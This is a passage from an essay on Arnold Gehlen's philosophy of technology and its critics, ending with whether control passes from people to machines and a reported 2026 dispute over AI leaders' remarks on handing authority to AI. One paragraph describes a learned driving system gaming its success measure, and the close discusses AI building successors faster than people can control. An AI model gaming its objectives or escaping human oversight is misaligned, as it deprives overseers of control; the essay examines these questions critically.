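The idea of compensation also assumes that people know what their machines are for. In *Zwecklose Technik*, Neuffer (2019) criticises what he calls the tool metaphor in Kapp, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan and Gehlen, who all describe technology as extending or replacing parts of the body. Neuffer objects that a thing is a tool only in relation to a definite purpose. He takes this from Aristotle, who held that a blind eye is an eye in name only, because it cannot do what eyes are for. Aristotle could also name the final purpose that all the others served, a good life. Modern writers kept the idea of the tool, Neuffer argues, but named either no final purpose or a very general one. Gehlen's was the empowerment of the deficient being, which would fit almost any invention.

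Neuffer thinks that technology often creates the purposes it serves. German towns used to set their clocks by the sun, and a sundial was enough for that. The railways needed one time for the whole country, and people now use elaborate equipment to keep a uniform world time that nobody wanted before there were trains. Smartphones led people to store enormous numbers of photographs and messages, and companies now offer digital assistants to sort the pictures and answer the messages. These assistants don't seem to make up for any bodily defect.

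A defender of Gehlen can still say that AI relieves people of burdens that earlier technology created, but then the human body explains only how technological development began. Something else must keep it going, such as competition between firms or people's habit of using whatever is available.

Neuffer's argument is weaker where he calls the idea of a universal tool paradoxical. A kitchen knife has many uses, which puzzles nobody because the cook has a purpose each time. Someone who asks a language model to shorten a letter also has a purpose. Neuffer admits that people can use the internet or a computer as a tool, but replies that this is true of everything, so we learn little about technology from it. This is a fair criticism of the word "tool", but the shortened letter is still just as useful to the person who wanted it.

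He also borrows a distinction from Thomas Aquinas that raises a problem for organ replacement. A hand belongs to one person, whereas an axe is separate from its user and anyone can pick it up. Someone who relies on a company's AI to remember things has replaced part of an organ with a separate tool, and the company can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

Gehlen was less attached to the tool metaphor than this criticism suggests, as Neuffer concedes. He described how modern researchers try out what they can do with a given technique "without a predetermined purpose", and he considered such experiments the link between technology and natural science. Much AI research fits this description, since developers train a model and then find out what it can do. The automatism thesis does not depend on usefulness either. Gehlen's theory therefore offers at least two explanations of AI that do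 not rely on human defects, and writers who cite only his idea of the deficient being leave out the parts that fit AI better.

### Bodies that tools helped to make

Compensation seems to require a human being who existed before technology and lacked something. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, denies that such a being ever existed. He mainly criticizes the postphenomenologists, philosophers who study how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. Their founder, Don Ihde, accepted that all known peoples have had technology, but he thought one could imagine humans living without it in a sheltered garden, eating fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they could have caught the fish and cracked the nuts without tools.

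Pavanini's alternative comes from the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler, who held that technology helped shape humans, including their bodies. Archaeologists have found stone tools in Kenya that are about 3.3 million years old, which makes them older than the genus *Homo*, which appeared around 2.8 million years ago. Once a group regularly chipped stones, individuals who were good at it were more likely to survive and have children, and their descendants were better at it still. Cooking changed the digestive system in a similar way. Pavanini cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's argument that humans could not survive on raw food alone.

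This reverses Gehlen's explanation. On this account, human digestion could become weak because earlier humans cooked, so weak digestion would not have been the reason they started cooking. Pavanini makes the same point on a shorter timescale with the example of glasses. Slight short-sightedness is not a disability in a society without writing, but it becomes one when everybody has to read.

Gehlen can answer part of this criticism. According to Nielsen, he held that humans are cultural beings by nature, and he never claimed that fully formed but helpless humans existed first and then invented tools. He gave the term "deficient being" only a "transitional value", meaning that it helps to introduce the comparison with animals but does not define what humans are. But he still explained the human body largely by its immaturity. He thought that humans keep features which other primates pass through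 before birth, and that a human baby is in effect born too early. Nielsen grants that scientists have attacked this biology. Gehlen's account also makes it hard to explain how such a helpless animal survived long enough to invent anything. Pavanini's account avoids this difficulty because it holds that tools came before the helplessness.

Pavanini uses this history to explain why AI offends people. Freud had listed three blows to human self-regard: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that much of the mind is unconscious. The philosopher and physicist Gerhard Vollmer added computers to the list. Pavanini argues that AI can diminish people only if they think their intelligence developed without technology. If writing and other techniques helped to form it, a clever machine is part of the same history.

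This is probably too optimistic about feelings. A chess player may know that boards, clocks and books made chess possible and still mind losing to a computer. The shame Anders described depends on who does better now and has little to do with where the ability came from. We also can't learn much from evolution about the effects of AI, which is too recent to have changed human genes through selection. Pavanini wants people to judge each case separately, and does not use the long history as a general argument for welcoming new technology. He mentions unemployment and surveillance as risks of AI.

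### Discipline or openness

The remaining objection is political. Gehlen joined the Nazi party on 1 May 1933 and in the same month stood in for the dismissed theologian Paul Tillich in Frankfurt. That November he signed the professors' declaration of support for Hitler. He became a professor in Leipzig in 1934 and later moved to Königsberg and Vienna. Klinger quotes a secret 1938 report in which the SS intelligence service called Gehlen "an effective factor in the political activation of philosophy".

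Klinger's main charge concerns *Der Mensch*, where Gehlen argued that humans, lacking firm instincts, have more energy than they need for survival and must bring it into order. He called the human being a creature of *Zucht*, which means both discipline and breeding. In Klinger's reading, Gehlen describes humans as defective so that leadership can appear necessary for life. Klinger adds that "the human being" who practises this discipline is really two groups, those who impose it and those who have to submit.

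Gehlen's career does not disprove his account of tools, and people can need habits without needing a Führer. But Klinger's remark about the two groups also applies to talk of AI as human relief. When a firm replaces its translators with a program, we can say that "the human being" has handed over a task, but the managers made the decision and the translators lost the work. Anyone who follows Anyanwu in recommending Gehlen's discipline and institutions as a safeguard for AI should say who will be in charge of them.

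Nielsen reads the same book much more favourably, and her reading is a good reply to the charge that Gehlen demeans humans. She sees the lack of fixed instincts as an openness that gives humans a special dignity. An animal's body is irreversibly specialised, whereas humans can still develop. Her best evidence is Gehlen's account of small children. A baby babbles, pulls faces and waves its arms without wanting anything in particular. It hears its own sounds, repeats them and gradually gains control of them. Nielsen stresses that the child meets the world more as an endless source of surprises than as a supply of things it needs.

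On this view, a machine that outperforms people at one task is no reason for shame, because it resembles the specialised animal. This extension of Nielsen's argument works better for chess computers than for language models, which can do many tasks. Her reading also does not fully answer Klinger, according to whom Gehlen wanted to turn the surplus energy she admires into disciplined work. Nielsen replies that the need for form comes from within this energy and nobody has to impose it from outside. This is convincing for a baby learning to speak, but less so for an adult whose employer sets the pace.

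Her defence also weakens the explanation of AI as compensation. If people act out of a surplus as well as out of need, some will build thinking machines because they are curious what will happen, rather than to make up for something they lack.

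## Whether control passes from people to machines

People may build machines out of need, out of curiosity or because they like things that run by themselves, and in every case they may end up with less control than before. They can lose control in two senses. A machine can take over the control of a task, as a thermostat does when it regulates a boiler that someone used to watch. Or a whole society can become unable to change the course of its technology, even if most people want to. Either can happen without the other. Lifts have run without attendants for decades without making people feel governed by them. In 1957, when people still operated nearly all the machines in the technical system, Gehlen believed that no one steered the system as a whole.

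### The superstructure and the rule of experts

Gehlen called this system the superstructure. He thought it old-fashioned to regard technology as applied science, because science, technology and industry had come to depend on one another. A physicist with a new problem often needs apparatus that does not exist yet, and has to work out with engineers what to build. Large firms run their own research institutes, and their grants keep poorly funded academic ones going. Gehlen thought it made no sense to ask whether the drug industry rests on biochemical research, on the firms that employ the researchers, or on the organisation that makes and sells the drugs.

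Nobody designed this arrangement. Gehlen cites, via Schmidt, the industrialist and politician Walther Rathenau, who wrote that mechanisation had grown up unintended and even unnoticed, like a natural process. But people can often steer what they did not plan. Most old towns, for example, grew without a plan, yet their councils decide where people may build.

Gehlen's stronger reason concerns dependence. According to Thies, Gehlen thought the superstructure had become independent of individuals' intentions and had produced a kind of technocracy, or rule by experts. Everyone has to submit to practical constraints (*Sachzwänge*), and experts gain a great deal of influence because only they understand these constraints. For example, engineers might give an energy minister two or three workable options for supplying electricity around the clock, leaving the minister little to decide. Gehlen's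 friend, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, shared this diagnosis, as did Theodor W. Adorno and Herbert Marcuse on the left.

They disagreed about whether to regret it. Thies stresses that Gehlen kept his distance from the cultural pessimism of many German philosophers and considered the superstructure good on the whole. Gehlen answered Rousseau's supposed call to go back to nature with the motto "back to culture". Early in the 1957 book, he remarks that lasting peace would require very advanced technology, because states could not otherwise check each other's weapons.

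The encyclopedia article *Gehlen, Arnold (1904–1976)*, however, calls Gehlen's analysis of his age "unrelievedly somber". He saw institutions dissolving as industrial society replaced agrarian society, and he did not count rising living standards as progress. Both readings have some merit, because Gehlen accepted the machines but worried about the family, the school, the professions and the law. He thought life would become meaningless without such institutions. Thies adds that Gehlen was no liberal and put duty within institutions above the individual's freedom to choose. The loss of individual control therefore troubled him less than it would trouble most of his readers today.

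The weak point in this argument is the idea of a constraint. The engineers' list is short because the country wants cheap power at every hour. The list would grow if people accepted higher prices or an occasional power cut, and no engineer can tell them whether they should.

### What Habermas took from Gehlen

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a similar objection in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), although he accepted much of Gehlen's account of technology. He was replying to Marcuse, who had called technology a historical project that reflects what a society's ruling interests intend to do with people and things. If Marcuse was right, a different society could have a different kind of technology. *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi 2023) explains how Habermas used Gehlen against this hope. Habermas wrote that if technology is a project at all,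 it belongs to the human species as a whole. Step by step, people detached purposive-rational action from the human body and moved it into tools and machines, starting with the functions of the hands and legs, then the production of energy, then the functions of the eyes, ears and skin, and finally those of the brain.

Purposive-rational action, which Habermas also calls "work", means choosing efficient means to a given end. He contrasts it with "interaction", in which people try to reach an understanding with one another. Engineers can calculate how high a dyke must be to hold back a certain flood. But if the dyke is too expensive, the people who live there must decide whose fields the river should flood, and they can only settle that by talking. Habermas calls such ethical and political questions "practical", as opposed to technical.

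Habermas describes work as regulated by its own results, which is also how Gehlen describes the action circle. They disagree about language. Gehlen counted speaking as an action circle too, but hearing myself speak only helps me say what I meant. Whether the neighbours agree about the dyke depends on whether they accept my reasons, and I cannot produce their agreement the way I produce a smooth board. Habermas can therefore accept Gehlen's sequence as a history of technology and still deny that politics belongs in it.

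Habermas thought that because modern governments were now mainly occupied with keeping the economy running, they treated political questions as technical ones and took them out of public discussion. He called the outlook that justifies this "technocratic consciousness". It is hard to argue with because it demands only efficiency and offers no picture of a good life that anyone could reject. Its supporters extend Gehlen's sequence to society itself, which they imagine as a self-regulating machine with people as its parts. But a self-regulating machine needs a goal, as a thermostat needs a temperature setting, and a society has to agree on its goals before anything can regulate it to meet them.

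Gehlen and Habermas therefore explain the energy minister's short list differently. Gehlen considers the constraints real, while Habermas thinks they are partly an appearance that arises when people forget they could discuss the goals. Habermas adds that social interests still determine the direction and pace of technical progress. He wanted to revive public debate and did not expect a better kind of machine to help.

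### Is technology neutral?

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology in the same critical tradition, objects that Habermas makes technology look neutral. If all technology serves the general human interest in mastering nature, we cannot criticise a particular machine for serving one group at the expense of another. Yet a factory owner may prefer a machine whose pace the workers cannot change. Someone who sees the machine only as an efficient means to an end will miss this, and look for domination in parliaments and offices but not in its design.

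The objection applies to Gehlen too, at least as Thies reads him. Thies takes Gehlen's remark about the flint hand axe to mean that any technology can be used for good or evil. He mentions Anders's reply that a hydrogen bomb has no morally good use, and adds that devices make some uses more likely and others less likely.

Oraldi defends Habermas by separating technique from technology. A technique is a procedure for reaching an end, such as the steps for cooking a meal well. Technology consists of the artificial things through which people deal with the world, and it always takes a particular form in a particular society. On this view, a technique may be neutral even when the machine that carries it out is not. Even if the wish to control our surroundings is as old as humanity, as Gehlen thought, a given device can still favour its owner. Oraldi also points out that people meet and express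 themselves through telephones and video games, so "work" describes these technologies badly.

This answers Feenberg, but it also revives a weaker form of Marcuse's hope, because if devices carry social interests, people could build them to carry better ones. Oraldi welcomes this, though Habermas might not have. Oraldi is less convincing when he calls weapons inherently political because anyone who uses one must divide the world into friends and enemies. Someone hunting deer with a bow does not do this. His other example is better. It comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a state with atom bombs needs a strict chain of command to keep them safe, whatever its constitution.

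### Who controls a driverless car?

Gehlen mentioned in passing that a car could in principle steer itself. Such a car is a good test of all these distinctions, because controlling a journey involves several decisions that a human driver makes together.

In a self-driving car, a control loop keeps the car in its lane, which used to be the driver's job. The passenger has given up a good deal of effort and attention but still decides where to go.

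Choosing the route is less simple, because software can find the quickest one but someone has to decide that quickest is best. Residents may want to keep through traffic off their street. The company that runs the service may want to send passengers past shops that pay for this, and a passenger who is reading would probably not notice.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Driving always involves some risk, so a driverless car needs rules about how fast to pass a school and how sure it must be that an object on the road is only a plastic bag. Human drivers make these decisions as they drive, and are held responsible if they get them wrong. In a driverless car, the manufacturer makes them in advance for thousands of vehicles, within whatever limits the law sets. The driver has lost control mostly to other people, so it would be misleading to say that the machine decides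 how much danger a child on the pavement should face.

A thermostat or a simple lane-keeping system only maintains a value that someone has set. With machine learning, engineers choose a measure of success, such as quick journeys without collisions, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. In the process, the system may acquire intermediate goals that nobody wrote down. A self-driving car might learn to edge out at junctions, for example, because other drivers then brake and let it through. The engineers still choose the measure and can change it, but they have to test the car to find out what it has learned to do to score well. They may also find that the measure left out something they cared about, such as courtesy to other drivers.

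Schmidt assumed that an automaton achieves the purpose people set for it. For a learning system, this is true only of the final purpose, and only to the extent that the measure of success expresses that purpose. Someone can therefore control the rules for learning and still be surprised by every junction.

### Predictable slaves and lively machines

People already disagreed in the 1960s about whether machines ought to surprise anyone. Müggenburg and Pias (2014), in *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?* ("Stupid slaves or lively artefacts?"), describe two groups who both appealed to cybernetics but wanted opposite things from it. One group consisted largely of businessmen and social reformers who hoped that automatic production would free people from routine. Leon Bagrit, a British computer manufacturer, argued in 1964 that automation had only one real purpose, "to help us to become full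 human beings". He expected machines to take over everything that follows a rule, including much of management, and people to make the remaining decisions. He insisted that a thinking machine was nonsense, and his argument more or less required this, since a machine that could think would have left nothing for people to do.

The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer applied the same division of labour to government. His Cybersyn project, in Chile in the early 1970s, was meant to let a central computer steer the economy. Software would make every decision that fitted a formula, and seven men would make the rest. The driverless car shows what is wrong with this division, because an engineer can easily put an acceptable risk into a formula, but deciding which risk is acceptable remains political. The American manifesto *The Triple Revolution* (1964) was clearer on this point. Its signatories told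 President Johnson that once machines could produce plenty of everything, the difficult question would be how to share it out.

The other group built machines that behaved unpredictably. At the University of Illinois, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby gave students a small box with two switches and two lamps and asked them to work out how the switches controlled the lamps. They could not, because the box changed its internal state after every move in a way that depended on its past. Heinz von Foerster, who ran the laboratory, called such machines "nontrivial". They become trivial if their internal state stops changing, because the same input then always gives the same output.

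Ashby's box was completely determined but unpredictable from outside, so a learning system that surprises us need not have purposes of its own. A manufacturer can make a learned driving system more predictable by stopping it from learning once it is on the road, which is roughly what von Foerster meant by trivialisation. Its engineers may still be unable to explain why it brakes when it does. Von Foerster thought a car should respond predictably to its driver, but he objected to people trying to make each other predictable, above all in schools. In 1962 his more adventurous colleague Gordon Pask looked forward to a self-organising car, in which continual adjustment rather than a rigid frame would hold the delicate parts in place.

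Bagrit's argument sounds much like Gehlen's theory of relief, but Müggenburg and Pias do not mention Gehlen or indicate that either group had read him. The only link in their account is Schmidt. They connect his 1941 slogan about regulating whatever can be regulated with Bagrit.

### What "autonomous" means

In Kant's moral philosophy, people are autonomous because they can give themselves the law they follow, whereas engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without a driver. In the doctoral thesis *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Schwarting (2023) uses the word in Kant's sense and concludes that people are giving up their autonomy to a technology that cannot itself be autonomous. Schwarting fears that people will fall back into what Kant called self-incurred immaturity, the habit of letting others think for them, and that nobody will be responsible for the results.

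Gehlen does not appear in the thesis's index, and his view was nearly the opposite, since he considered it a relief to be spared a decision. Schwarting's fear seems exaggerated for driving, since people rarely exercise moral freedom when they change lanes. It is much more reasonable when someone lets a program decide whether they should leave a job or report a colleague, because part of the point of such decisions is to make them oneself.

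Technical autonomy has since become a subject in its own right. *Handbuch Technikphilosophie* (Gutmann, Wiegerling and Rathgeber 2024) includes a chapter on it by Bruno Gransche and another on AI and autonomous systems by Klaus Mainzer. Both chapters are grouped with current debates, while Philosophical Anthropology, Gehlen's school, is in the historical part. This arrangement does not show whether Gransche or Mainzer draws on Gehlen. The handbook's introduction raises a difficulty for Habermas's remedy, because competition and security keep much of the newest technology secret. The public can hardly debate a car's risk settings if the manufacturer will not disclose them.

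### The dispute of November 2026

The question of control became front-page news in late 2026, without reference to Gehlen. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity should in many cases hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many other cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

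Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed AI governing society and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quoted Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

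Amodei's distinction is close to the one Habermas drew between technical and political questions. People who favour handing decisions to machines argue that once driverless cars are demonstrably safer, it is logical for humans to drive far less. This argument works fairly well for driving because almost everyone wants fewer deaths. It does not apply to an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, which Amodei described in a 2024 essay as one possible future. Such an economy has no agreed measure comparable to the accident rate, because people disagree about what deserves a reward, and better statistics would not make them agree.

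Society may lose control as the tasks it hands to machines add up, even if each task is harmless. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. This could happen without any government handing over power. Of the scenarios in the dispute, this is the closest to Gehlen's superstructure, though Gehlen still expected experts to understand the system.

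The distinction between task and society is hardest to maintain when the task is building AI. Writing software is one of Amodei's examples of a task, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September. Amodei wants humans to keep supervising AI development, because AI systems that develop their successors too independently could improve faster than people can control or adapt to them.
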